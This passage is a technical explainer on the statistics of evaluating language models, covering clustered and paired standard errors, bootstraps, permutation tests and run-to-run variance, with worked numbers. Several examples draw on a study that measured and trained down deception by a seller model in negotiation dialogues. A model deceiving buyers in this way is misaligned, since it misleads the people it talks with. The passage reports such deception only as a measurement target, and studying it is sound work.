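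The method assumes that the clusters are independent, but scenarios sometimes aren't. A hundred scenarios built from five templates may provide closer to five independent observations than a hundred. In the teaching task of Abdulhai and colleagues, several hundred dialogues drew on 27 student personas, each with its own learning style. To make a claim about other kinds of students, an analyst should group those dialogues by persona, even when the lesson topics differ.

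### Forty conversations from ten personas

Abdulhai and colleagues tested their trained models on 40 new conversations built from 10 personas, or four per persona if they divided them evenly. They published standard deviations and no intraclass correlation, so any correction needs an assumed value of ρ:

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Independent conversations that 40 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 40 |
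| 0.1 | 1.3 | 31 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 3.1 | 13 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 10 |

With ρ at 0.4, as in the running example, and an assumed standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error is 0.047. Treating the 40 conversations as independent would give 0.032. The true ρ could be well above or below 0.4. Personas differ widely in how hard they are to play, which would raise ρ, but the conversations also ranged from 10 to 60 lines, which probably adds variation within each persona and so lowers ρ.

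Ten clusters are also too few to estimate the standard error reliably. The estimate depends on the spread of the ten persona averages, however many conversations there are. If cluster averages are roughly normally distributed, a standard error estimated from N clusters is typically off by a fraction of about 1/√(2(N − 1)), which is 7% for 100 clusters, 24% for ten and 41% for four. The basic clustered formula also tends to underestimate the standard error, by about 5% with ten clusters and 13% with four.

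The usual remedy is to calculate the standard error from the scenario averages and take the multiplier from the t distribution, using the number of scenarios instead of the number of dialogues. For ten personas, the multiplier is 2.26 and the 95% interval is ±0.11, compared with ±0.06 when the dialogues are treated as independent and the multiplier is 1.96. For the design with 4 scenarios and 100 dialogues each, the multiplier is 3.18 and the interval is about ±0.23, so a mean of 0.62 would have an interval from 0.39 to 0.85. Bowyer and colleagues' warning about tests with fewer than a few hundred data points therefore also applies to a study with thousands of dialogues if they come from only a few scenarios. The bootstrap doesn't solve this, even if it resamples whole scenarios.

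### Are the scenarios a sample or the whole target?

All of this treats the scenarios as a sample from a larger population. For a claim about the tested scenarios alone, their difficulty is fixed, so the term σ²(scenario)/N drops out:

SE² = σ²(repeat)/(NK)

For the running example, this gives a standard error of √(0.03/400) = 0.009. Treating all dialogues as independent gives 0.011, which is too small for a claim about new scenarios and too large for a claim about these 100 scenarios.

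There is a reasonable case for treating the list of scenarios as fixed. Hardly anyone draws scenarios at random. A team writes them by hand or generates them with a language model, and nobody could say exactly which population they represent. Miller describes the larger population as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. A standard error that allows for repeated draws from such a population can look more rigorous than it is. Some lists are also the whole target of the evaluation. If an airline requires its chatbot to handle 50 specified complaints, its managers want to know how it handles those 50. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions.

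The argument for treating the scenarios as a sample is that people rarely care about the particular ones used. They read "method B scores 0.65 at negotiation" as a claim about negotiation in general, and authors usually mean it that way. The team could easily have written a different hundred scenarios, and the score would then have been different even if the dialogues involved no randomness. Wang argues that most tests measure an underlying ability, and that it is incorrect to base confidence intervals only on variation between reruns, as is done for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

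The sampling view fits most comparisons of training methods, because their conclusions go beyond the test set. The objection about imaginary populations is a reason to trust the standard error less, but not to make it smaller. If a team happened to write unusually easy scenarios, the true error would be larger than the standard error of 0.017 implies. The fixed view is right for checking whether an update has broken something on an established list.

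If a team samples scenarios at random from a finite list, the scenario term is multiplied by 1 − N/M, where N is the number of scenarios sampled and M is the length of the list. If the 100 scenarios were drawn at random from the 500 that the team cares about, the factor would be 0.8 and the standard error would be 0.015.

### How much repeats vary in practice

The best measurements of repeat variation come from agent tasks, in which a model uses tools to solve a problem, rather than from conversations. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 coding-agent trajectories for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran three models with two *scaffolds* (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings. Each of the 12 combinations attempted each of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times.

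Across single runs of the same combination, the highest and lowest success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A paper that reported only one run could have published any figure in that range. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Many published improvements are only two or three points, so some may be due to chance.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. Qwen3-32B, with one of the scaffolds, still scored between 19.8% and 25.2%. Bjarnason and colleagues traced one pair of temperature-zero runs that were identical for 93 tokens and diverged at the 94th. One run then searched for a piece of code in a single file, while the other searched a whole directory. The first put its change in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded.

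All ten runs used the same 500 tasks, so these ranges reflect only the repeat term. Their published figures also allow a rough estimate of the scenario term. A model called DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks on average with one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. For a single run, the formula for success rates gives a total standard error of 2.1 points. Subtracting the squares leaves 1.8 points for the choice of tasks, and the implied ρ is about 0.77. For claims about these 500 tasks, averaging ten runs cuts the standard error from 1.0 to 0.3 points. For claims about similar tasks in general, it only cuts it from 2.1 to about 1.8. (Ten runs determine the standard deviation only roughly, so these figures are approximate.)

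Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the intraclass correlation by running most models 64 times on each question. On GAIA, a test of general assistants that use tools, the correlation ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.496 to 0.735. Their estimate of the scenario variance includes the random variation left in each question's average score, but this adds little with 64 runs per question.

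The choice of n strongly affects the width of a confidence interval. The paper reports that GPT-4o answered 22.7% of the 53 easiest GAIA questions correctly, with an interval of about ±9 points. It also gives a formula that counts every attempt as independent, which would have produced an interval of ±1.4 points. The wider interval is the right one for claims about how GPT-4o would do on other questions.

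Mustahsan and colleagues read a high intraclass correlation as a good sign, because it means that a model gives similar results each time it tries a question. It also means that extra repeats add almost no information to a study. A low value doesn't necessarily mean the model is erratic. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.304 on the hardest questions, but its variance between repeats was about 0.04, roughly half of what it was on the easiest ones. GPT-4o got only 6.6% of the hardest questions right, so its results differed little from question to question, and even a small variance between repeats made up most of the total variance.

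Dialogues may behave differently, since a simulated user adds randomness that a coding task doesn't have. *FIGS*, the sycophancy benchmark, gives a rough upper limit on ρ for its own scenarios. It reports that when a scenario was repeated, the pass/fail verdict changed in about a quarter of the pairs. The probability that two runs of a scenario disagree is twice the variance across repeats, so that variance was about 0.125. The total variance of a pass/fail score can't exceed 0.25, so the average ρ is at most 0.5. The running example's 0.4 is within that limit.

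Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the repeat term. For example, a model's chance of answering correctly might be spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true/false questions. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. The repeat variance disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance of a single answer is unchanged. Wang found a similar trade-off on a test of code reasoning, where a lower temperature reduced the noise between repeated answers but increased the noise between questions, leaving the total about the same. Changing the temperature can also change the score being measured. DeepSWE-preview's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when Bjarnason and colleagues set the temperature to zero.

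### Dialogues of different lengths

Many dialogue scores are averages over turns. Abdulhai and colleagues, for example, score a conversation by the share of lines that fit the speaker's persona. When dialogues differ in length, the overall average depends on whether each dialogue or each turn counts equally. If one dialogue has 5 scored turns averaging 0.9 and another has 30 averaging 0.5, the overall average is 0.70 when each dialogue counts equally but 0.56 when each turn does, because the long dialogue supplies most of the turns.

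An average that counts each dialogue equally describes the quality of a typical conversation, while one that counts each turn equally describes a typical turn. Both are legitimate, but the turn average is risky for comparing training methods because the model under test can influence how long a dialogue lasts. If one method's bad conversations end quickly and another's run long, the turn average gives the second method's failures more weight. Counting dialogues equally avoids this and is usually the better default.

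Weighting scenarios equally also keeps the standard error simple. An average over five turns is noisier than one over thirty, but the spread of the scenario averages already includes that extra noise. A team that prefers to average over all turns can still use the clustered formula, with turns as the observations and scenarios as the clusters.

If the researchers set the dialogue lengths, they should give every scenario the same mix of lengths. Length then affects all the scenario averages in a similar way and adds little to their spread.

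### Discarded dialogues

Some dialogues are hard to score because the simulator departs from its role, a reply comes back empty, or the conversation hits a time limit. Abdulhai and colleagues regenerated text when a model departed from its role. Mustahsan and colleagues recorded timeouts and unrecoverable errors as wrong answers, reasoning that users would experience them as failures.

Discarding dialogues has only a small effect on the standard error. If 40 of 400 are discarded at random, some scenarios have three dialogues instead of four, and the clustered formula handles the uneven numbers. The effect on the mean can be much larger, because dialogues seldom fail at random. Suppose that in the running example, method B's mean of 0.65 came from 360 dialogues after the team discarded 40 as invalid. If those 40 would have scored 0.30 on average, B's mean over all 400 would be 0.615, slightly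 below A's 0.62. The standard error doesn't reflect this bias, because it is calculated only from the remaining dialogues.

Regenerating a failed dialogue until it works has the same effect as discarding it, but is harder to notice because the final count is still 400. Whether this is acceptable depends on what caused the failure. A server outage is unrelated to the model under test, so rerunning the dialogue is harmless. If the model's own behaviour caused the failure, it should count in the model's score. In unclear cases, a team can calculate the mean twice, giving the missing dialogues the lowest possible score and then the highest. For B, the two means would be 0.585 and 0.685, a range far wider than the 0.03 lead the team wants to interpret.

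## The standard error of the difference between two methods

With the correct standard error of 0.017 for each mean, the 95% intervals in the running example are 0.59 to 0.65 for method A and 0.62 to 0.68 for method B. The overlap doesn't mean that the test found no difference, because each interval describes only one method's average. The difference between the averages has its own standard error, which depends on whether the two methods were tested on the same scenarios.

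### When the two means are independent

Let e_A and e_B be the errors in the two means, that is, how far each observed mean lies from its true value. The error in the difference is e_B − e_A, and its square is:

(e_B − e_A)² = e_A² + e_B² − 2e_A e_B

Over imaginary repeats of the study, the squares average out to the squared standard errors, and the product averages out to the covariance of the two errors:

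SE²(difference) = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2Cov(e_A, e_B)

If each method has its own random sample of scenarios, the two errors are unrelated and the covariance is zero. This gives the *unpaired* standard error:

SE(unpaired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

For the running example, the standard error of the difference is √(0.000275 + 0.000275) = √0.00055 = 0.023. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives the *z-score*, here 0.03/0.023 = 1.3. The *p-value* is the probability of observing a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the true difference were zero. Here it is about 0.20, so the unpaired calculation gives little reason to prefer B. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.016 to 0.076.

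### Overlapping error bars

People often judge a difference by checking whether the error bars overlap. Bars that extend one standard error each way stop overlapping when the gap between the means exceeds SE_A + SE_B. The correct yardstick, √(SE_A² + SE_B²), is always shorter than that sum, just as the long side of a right-angled triangle is shorter than the other two sides together. When both means have the same standard error, the sum is 2 standard errors and the square root is 1.41. Bars that just touch therefore correspond to z = 2/1.41 = 1.41. The same arithmetic works for 95% intervals, whose arms are 1.96 times as long:

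| Gap between the means, in standard errors of one mean | z | p | One-standard-error bars | 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.16 | Just touch | Overlap |
| 2.77 | 1.96 | 0.05 | Separate | Overlap |
| 3.92 | 2.77 | 0.006 | Separate | Just touch |

If two methods were identical, their one-standard-error bars would not overlap in about one comparison out of six. With 95% intervals, any gap between 2.77 and 3.92 standard errors is statistically significant even though the intervals overlap.

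Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, compared the standard test with the rule that two estimates differ only if their confidence intervals don't overlap. When the intervals don't overlap, the standard test also finds a difference, but the overlap rule misses real differences more often. They advise against using the rule for formal tests unless the analyst knows its flaws and lacks the information for a better method. Payton, Greenstone and Schenker (2003), in *Overlapping confidence intervals or standard error intervals*, used algebra and simulations to examine both confidence intervals and standard error intervals.

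Ryan and Leadbetter (2002), in *On The Misuse Of Confidence Intervals For Two Means*, cite a survey of Texas pupils about bicycle helmets. The share who agreed that students must wear helmets differed by 25 percentage points between younger and older pupils. The two groups' 95% confidence intervals overlapped slightly, but the p-value for the difference was 0.0099.

For reading a graph quickly, *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) suggests the rule of thumb that two independent 95% intervals can overlap by about half the length of one arm before p rises to 0.05. Alternatively, one can draw 84% intervals, whose arms are about 1.405 standard errors long. Two such arms add up to 2.81 standard errors, close to the 2.77 gap at which p equals 0.05.

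This close match holds only for independent means with roughly equal standard errors. Armstrong and Poirier (2025), in *Decoupling Visualization and Testing when Presenting Confidence Intervals*, reanalysed a political experiment with 30 possible comparisons between groups. Checking whether 95% intervals overlapped gave the wrong result for seven of them, while 84% intervals gave the right result for all 30. They warn that 84% intervals won't always work, because the right level depends on the ratio of the standard errors and on the correlation between the estimates. They propose running the proper tests first and then looking for an interval level at which the overlaps match the results.

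### Pairing by scenario

Methods A and B were tested on the same 100 scenarios, so the errors in their mean scores are not independent. If the team wrote too many difficult scenarios, both means will be too low, but much of that shared error cancels in the difference. A *paired comparison* accounts for this by subtracting one method's score from the other's on each scenario, then calculating the standard error from those differences.

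The four scenarios used earlier to illustrate clustering show the effect. Method A's averages are the same as before, and method B's are new invented numbers:

| Scenario | A's average | B's average | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.90 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | +0.08 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.32 | +0.07 |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| Standard error | 0.124 | 0.119 | 0.018 |

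Each standard error is the standard deviation of the column divided by √4. The unpaired formula would give √(0.124² + 0.119²) = 0.17 for the difference, more than nine times the paired figure of 0.018. The scenarios vary enormously in difficulty, but they do so for both methods, and B's advantage is similar in most of them. (With only four scenarios, the multiplier from the t distribution is 3.18, so even the paired 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.11.)

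In general, let dₛ be B's average minus A's average in scenario s. The mean of these differences equals the difference between the two overall means, so pairing leaves the estimate unchanged. Its standard error is:

SE(paired) = (standard deviation of the dₛ) / √N

The differences vary for two reasons. B's true advantage may be larger in some scenarios than in others, and each average also contains the luck of its K dialogues. The luck is independent for the two methods, so its variances add:

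Var(dₛ) = σ²_A(scenario) + σ²_B(scenario) − 2Cov(μ_A, μ_B) + [σ²_A(repeat) + σ²_B(repeat)]/K

Here μ_A and μ_B are the methods' true averages in a scenario. Miller points out that only these true averages contribute to the covariance. Pairing therefore helps to the extent that the same scenarios are easy or hard for both methods.

For the running example, suppose that both methods have the scenario variance of 0.02 and repeat variance of 0.03 used earlier, and that their true scenario averages have a correlation of 0.8 (also invented). The calculation has four steps:

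1. The covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations: 0.8 × √0.02 × √0.02 = 0.016.
2. The variance of B's true advantage across scenarios is 0.02 + 0.02 − 2 × 0.016 = 0.008.
3. The luck of four dialogues per method adds (0.03 + 0.03)/4 = 0.015, so Var(dₛ) is 0.023.
4. With 100 scenarios, the standard error is √(0.023/100) = 0.015.

The z-score is now 0.03/0.015 = 2.0, compared with 1.3 for the unpaired calculation on the same dialogues. The result is borderline, with a p-value of about 0.05. With a multiplier of 1.96, the 95% interval starts just above zero, but with 1.98, the multiplier for 100 scenarios, it starts just below zero. The difference between these multipliers is too small to justify announcing a winner in one case and a tie in the other.

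A reader can also calculate the paired error from published standard errors, if the authors give the correlation r between the methods' observed scores:

SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r SE_A SE_B)

Miller recommends publishing this correlation for that reason. The correlation must be between the observed scenario averages, which are less correlated than the true averages because of sampling noise. In the running example it is 0.016/0.0275 = 0.58. Using the true correlation of 0.8 in this formula would give a standard error of 0.010 and an unjustified z of 2.9.

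If the correlation is positive but unpublished, the unpaired standard error is a cautious substitute. If one method does well on the dialogues where the other does badly, the correlation is negative, and the paired error is still correct even though it is larger than the unpaired one.

Ignoring both the clustering and the pairing can give an almost correct standard error by accident. Treating all 800 dialogues as independent gives √(0.05/400 + 0.05/400) = 0.016, close to the paired 0.015. Ignoring the clustering makes the standard error too small and ignoring the pairing makes it too large, and with four dialogues per scenario the two mistakes nearly cancel. With 20 dialogues per scenario, the same calculation would give 0.007, while the correct standard error would be 0.010.

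Pairing doesn't change the standard error if the claim concerns only these 100 scenarios. Their difficulty is then fixed, so the only randomness comes from sampling the dialogues, and the standard error is √(0.015/100) = 0.012.

Ryan and Leadbetter note that pairing makes overlapping error bars even less informative, because separate intervals leave out the correlation. In the running example, even the 84% intervals overlap by a third of their width, although z is 2.0.

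### How large the two kinds of noise are in practice

Wang measured paired errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests mostly of coding, mathematics and general knowledge. Wang separated data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from differences between repeated answers to the same question. In a paired comparison, data noise is how much one model's true advantage varies from question to question.

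When two similar models each answer about a fraction p of the questions correctly, the variance of their paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's score. The standard error of the paired difference is therefore usually about the same as the standard error of one model's mean. The unpaired variance would be about twice as large, so pairing typically cuts the standard error by a factor of √2.

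Wang's explanation assumes that two models have the same chance u of answering a given question correctly, and that u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution across questions. This distribution is U-shaped, so the models get most questions nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The difference between their scores on a question has variance 2u(1 − u), which averages p(1 − p) across questions.

The paired prediction noise was also usually larger than the paired data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of the standard error from variation between repeated answers. For a single model's average, differences in question difficulty often cause most of the noise, so extra answers to the same questions reduce it little. Pairing removes most of the noise from shared difficulty, and averaging several answers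 per question then reduces much of what is left.

Wang illustrates the combined effect with HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
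| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Either measure alone removes about a quarter of the gap needed, but together they remove most of it. (The last column gives the observed gap that would count as significant. A true difference of exactly that size would reach significance in only about half of all studies.)

The most relevant example for training methods compares two training runs, A and B, that started from the same checkpoint. The researchers tested both repeatedly during training on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and B scored higher throughout. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. The paired analysis gave z = 1.7, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised z to 3.5.

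That increase is close to what we would expect from the noise measurements. In these runs the data noise was about a sixth of the prediction noise. In units where the prediction variance is 1, the total variance is 1 + 1/36 for one answer per task and 1/5 + 1/36 for an average of five. The standard error therefore falls by a factor of about 2.1, which would raise 1.7 to about 3.6. However, averaging over checkpoints slightly changes the question, because the result describes a stretch of training instead of one finished model.

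Each run answered the same 500 tasks at every step, so the variation in its curve reflects prediction noise and changes in the model, but not the choice of tasks. If the noise from the choice of tasks were large, the order of two clearly separated curves could still reverse on a different set of tasks.

These findings may not fully carry over to dialogues. All of Wang's measurements come from tests that score answers as correct or incorrect, and they don't adjust for clusters of related questions. Graded dialogue scores usually have a variance well below p(1 − p). In the running example, the variance of a single score is 0.05, while 0.62 × 0.38 is 0.24. The rule of thumb about standard errors fits that example better, since the standard error is 0.015 for the paired difference and 0.017 for each mean, but the example's numbers are invented.

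A simulated user adds randomness on every turn, which probably makes the repeat term larger and averaging more useful. Different training methods can also change which scenarios are hard. One seller might fail with suspicious buyers because it exaggerates, and another might fail with run-down houses because it admits every defect. Their scenario averages would then correlate weakly, and pairing would help less than it does for two similar models on mathematics problems. A team can check this by calculating the correlation between the two methods' scenario averages in its own data.

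Wang also notes that averaging over enough repeated answers can make a gap highly significant even though it may be too small to matter, as when one model has a 60% chance of success on every question and another has 61%. In some tasks, a user could take a majority vote over many answers, and both models would then be right every time. This objection is weaker for dialogues, since a customer normally has only one conversation and can't take a vote.

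### What the two methods can share

Pairing requires that both checkpoints face the same scenarios, including the same personas, because the persona can affect a dialogue's score as much as the task does. If the checkpoint trained with method A tried to sell houses to trusting buyers and the one trained with method B tried to sell the same houses to suspicious buyers, subtracting the scores would not remove the buyers' influence.

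The simulator and the judge should also be identical for both methods, with the same model version, instructions and temperature. A judge that scores every dialogue 0.05 too low shifts both means equally and leaves the difference unchanged. If only method B's dialogues went to that judge, B's 0.03 lead would become a 0.02 deficit, with no change in the standard error. When the simulator or judge is a commercial service, it is sensible to alternate between the methods scenario by scenario, so that an unannounced update affects both. Sharing a judge doesn't remove the bias from a preference for one method's style, because that preference shifts only one of the means.

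The order of the repeated dialogues within a scenario is arbitrary, so the team should average each method's dialogues before subtracting, rather than pair A's first dialogue with B's first. If several scenarios share a persona or a template, the team can apply the clustered formula to the differences, with each such group as a cluster.

Sharing a random seed does not reliably pair the randomness in sampling between two checkpoints. The seed fixes the sequence of random numbers that the software uses to choose tokens, but the same random number can select different tokens from each checkpoint. Suppose "The" is the first token on the software's list, and the software picks it if the random number is below its probability. With a random number of 0.47, a checkpoint that gives "The" a probability of 0.50 writes "The", while one that gives it 0.45 writes something else.

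Once two checkpoints pick different tokens, their conversations diverge, and the next random numbers apply to different sets of probabilities. The random numbers also stop lining up with the same points in the conversation if one reply is five tokens longer. If the checkpoints would pick the same token 98% of the time, the probability that their texts still match after 200 tokens is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. Wang therefore calls a fixed seed a brittle way to reduce noise, one that works only for the exact same model.

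A shared seed can still help with random choices that the software makes before the conversation starts, such as the buyer's budget, though writing those choices into the scenario is simpler. Each scenario should have its own seed, because reusing one seed for all of them could make their results correlated, while the standard error is calculated as if they were independent.

### Resampling whole scenarios

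For a simple average of differences, the formula for the paired error is sufficient. The bootstrap gives nearly the same answer and also works for quantities without a convenient formula. For a paired comparison it has to resample whole scenarios:

1. For each scenario, average A's dialogues, average B's dialogues and subtract. The running example gives 100 differences.
2. Draw 100 scenarios at random from the 100, allowing repeats. A scenario that comes up twice counts twice, with both methods' averages.
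3. Calculate the mean difference for this new list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Use the standard deviation of the 10,000 means as the standard error, and the range that contains their middle 95% as the confidence interval.

Drawing individual dialogues instead would treat dialogues from the same scenario as independent. Drawing scenarios separately for A and B would lose the pairing and give the larger standard error of 0.023 again. Resampling the dialogues within each chosen scenario is also unnecessary, because the scenario averages already include the random variation among their dialogues and resampling would count it twice.

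A *sign-flip permutation test* is a useful check because it doesn't rely on the normal distribution. If the two methods were interchangeable, swapping their labels in a scenario would give equally likely data, and the swap changes only the sign of that scenario's difference. The test flips the signs at random many times and calculates the mean difference each time. The p-value is the share of these means that are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

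*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a free software library for comparing language models, provides this test alongside a bootstrap interval. For up to 12 items, it goes through every combination of signs. The small example above has four differences, 0.05, 0.08, 0.00 and 0.07, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The mean is as far from zero as the observed 0.05 only when the three nonzero differences all have the same sign, which happens in 4 of the 16. The p-value is therefore 0.25, which is much weaker evidence of a difference than the paired z of 2.8 suggests.

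With four scenarios, this test cannot give a p-value below 2/16, or 0.125, however consistent the results are. It needs at least six scenarios to get below 0.05. With larger sets, the software samples the combinations in rounds. Chandrahas notes that the smallest possible p-value is then 1/(number of rounds + 1), so 999 rounds can't give less than 0.001. For the running example, the test would give a p-value of about 0.05, which agrees with the formula.

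### Intervals for percentage reductions

Papers often express a difference as a percentage of a baseline. Abdulhai and colleagues report that PPO reduced deception by 77.6% relative to the instruction-tuned Llama. This figure is 1 − R, where R = 0.11/0.49 = 0.224 is the ratio of PPO's average to the baseline's. Both averages are uncertain.

When the errors are small relative to the means, the percentage error in a ratio is approximately the percentage error in the top number minus the one in the bottom number. Squaring and averaging, as for a difference, gives:

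(SE_R/R)² ≈ (SE_P/m_P)² + (SE_L/m_L)² − 2Cov/(m_P m_L)

Here m_P and m_L are the means for PPO and Llama, and Cov is the covariance of their errors. The published standard deviations are 0.21 for PPO and 0.15 for Llama. With 40 independent dialogues for each and no pairing, the standard errors are 0.033 and 0.024. These are 30% and 5% of their means, so R has a relative error of √(0.30² + 0.05²), or about 31%. R is then 0.224 ± 0.135 at the 95% level. Since the true number of dialogues is unknown, the table shows several possibilities:

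| Independent dialogues per model | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|
| 40 | 64% to 91% |
| 400 | 73% to 82% |
| 2,400 | 76% to 79% |

PPO clearly scored lower than Llama in every case, but the decimal in "77.6%" implies far more precision than even 2,400 dialogues would provide.

Nearly all of the uncertainty here comes from PPO's average, because 0.11 is small compared with its standard error. When two means are close, the baseline's error matters just as much as the other mean's. In the running example, method B's score is 4.8% higher than A's. If the methods had faced separate scenarios, treating A's mean as exact would give an interval of ±5.2 percentage points, and including its error would widen this to ±7.6. Because they faced the same scenarios, the interval actually runs from about 0% to 10%. This is as borderline as the interval for the difference, because expressing the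 difference as a percentage adds no evidence.

The approximation is unreliable when the baseline is close to zero relative to its standard error, because a tiny change in the denominator can then change the ratio greatly. *Fieller's method* avoids this by testing possible ratios one at a time. It keeps a ratio R if the absolute value of m_P − R × m_L is at most 1.96 times the standard error of that difference. For 40 dialogues, it also gives 64% to 91%. A team with the original scores can instead use the scenario bootstrap, calculating both means and their ratio from each resampled list, which automatically accounts for the pairing.

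The choice of baseline can change the reported reduction by more than the sampling error. Abdulhai and colleagues trained the PPO model from the version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning, which scored 0.42 in the same table. The reduction is 74% relative to that model and 70% relative to the SFT model, which scored 0.37. Both figures lie outside the interval for 2,400 dialogues.

A percentage reduction also requires a scale on which zero means no deception. The raw deception score is negative when a conversation brings the buyer's beliefs closer to the truth, and the published values are normalized to lie between 0 and 1. If normalization turned the lowest possible raw score into 0, a conversation that left the buyer's beliefs unchanged would score 0.5, and "77.6% less deception" would have no clear meaning. The difference of 0.38 would still be valid, because moving the zero point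 shifts both averages equally.

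## Variation between training runs of the same method

After pairing, method B's lead of 0.03 in the running example is 2.0 standard errors. But each method's 400 dialogues come from a single checkpoint. If the team trained B again with a new seed, it would get a different checkpoint, whose true average might be higher or lower. The team can't measure this variation by sampling more dialogues from the first checkpoint, because they all come from the same training run.

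The standard error therefore supports a claim about these two checkpoints, but not about the two methods. The same problem would arise if a grower compared two apple varieties by weighing 400 apples from one tree of each. The weights would show which tree bears heavier apples, but that tree might just have better soil.

### Adding training runs to the standard error

Let σ²(run) be the variance of the true averages of all the checkpoints that a method could produce. Suppose that the team trains R checkpoints and tests each one with K dialogues in each of the same N scenarios. The squared standard error of the method's mean then has three terms:

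SE² = σ²(run)/R + σ²(scenario)/N + σ²(repeat)/(NKR)

Each term is the variance from one source divided by the number of independent draws from that source. Extra runs don't shrink the scenario term, because every checkpoint is evaluated on the same scenarios.

For the difference between two methods, pairing replaces the scenario term with the variance of B's true advantage across scenarios, which is 0.008 in the running example. The run terms add up, since A's luck in training is independent of B's. Let both methods have a between-run standard deviation of 0.02 (another invented number), so that σ²(run) is 0.0004. With one run each:

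SE = √(2 × 0.0004 + 0.008/100 + 2 × 0.03/400) = √0.00103 = 0.032

The standard error has more than doubled from 0.015, and z has fallen from 2.0 to 0.9. The 95% interval for the difference now runs from −0.03 to 0.09. More than three quarters of the variance comes from the two training runs, so extra dialogues hardly help:

| Design for each method | Dialogues per method | Standard error of the difference | z |
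|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 4 dialogues per scenario | 400 | 0.032 | 0.9 |
| 1 run, 20 dialogues per scenario | 2,000 | 0.030 | 1.0 |
| 1 run, unlimited dialogues per scenario | Unlimited | 0.030 | 1.0 |
| 5 runs, 1 dialogue per scenario from each | 500 | 0.019 | 1.6 |
| 5 runs, 4 dialogues per scenario from each | 2,000 | 0.016 | 1.8 |

Five hundred dialogues spread over five checkpoints give more information about the method than any number of dialogues from one checkpoint. Even with the five-checkpoint design, a lead of 0.03 falls just short of statistical significance.

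These figures assume no interaction between runs and scenarios, meaning that a lucky run raises a checkpoint's score equally in every scenario. But one run might produce a seller that does well with suspicious buyers, and another a seller that does well with trusting ones. Part of the 0.008 would then come from the particular checkpoints and would shrink with more runs. This matters little in the example, where the standard error for five runs would be between 0.014 and 0.016. It matters more when a run changes the scores of a whole group of scenarios together, because that variation doesn't average out over 100 scenarios.

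A team with several runs can calculate most of this directly. It averages each checkpoint's dialogues over the same scenarios and treats the R averages for each method as the observations. Their standard deviation, s, already includes the noise from sampling dialogues, so s/√R is the right standard error for a claim about the method on these scenarios. For a claim about scenarios in general, the team also averages each scenario's difference over the runs, takes the variance of those averages, divides it by N and adds it to the squared standard error. This counts the noise from sampling dialogues twice, but in the example it only raises the result from 0.016 to 0.017.

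With one run per method, there is no spread to measure, and the size of σ(run) has to come from somewhere else.

### How much training runs differ

The spread between runs can be larger than the differences researchers are trying to explain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained several language models to reason in Greek. Accuracy hardly changed, so they spent several weeks building new training sets to improve it. They then trained a model three times with the same recipe, changing only the seed, which set the starting values of the trainable weights and the order of the training examples. Each checkpoint answered the same 1,000 questions, choosing the top-scoring token at every step. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect on accuracy they had been interpreting.

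They contrast the range with ±3.4 points of sampling error from the choice of 1,000 questions. For an accuracy near 75%, the formula for success rates gives a standard error of 1.4 points, so the 3.4 is probably closer to a 95% margin than to a standard error. The standard deviation between runs is larger on either reading, at 4.4 points, but it is very uncertain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval for it from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

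The low score looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. The checkpoint that scored 68.7 left out the requested answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. It scored 35.6 on logic questions, while the others scored 56.2 and 54.0. If the overall score weights the three subject areas equally, logic accounts for most of the drop. This run affected one group of questions far more than the rest, contrary to the assumption in the running example.

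Other measurements varied little between the three checkpoints. All three reasoned almost entirely in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning was between 132 and 152 words. A team that knows how much accuracy varies between runs therefore can't assume that politeness, honesty or conversation length varies by the same amount.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same base model 15 times over their project, using two kinds of recipe. Six runs used only examples with written-out reasoning, and nine added a second phase that included ordinary instruction data. With each run counted as one observation, average accuracy was 73.6 for the reasoning-only runs and 66.7 for the two-phase runs. A permutation test that shuffled the recipe labels among the runs gave a p-value of 0.0008. However, the runs also used different versions of the training data. Shuffling only within each version left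 just 16 possible arrangements, and the p-value rose to 0.125. The result is promising but needs to be tested in a study designed to compare the recipes.

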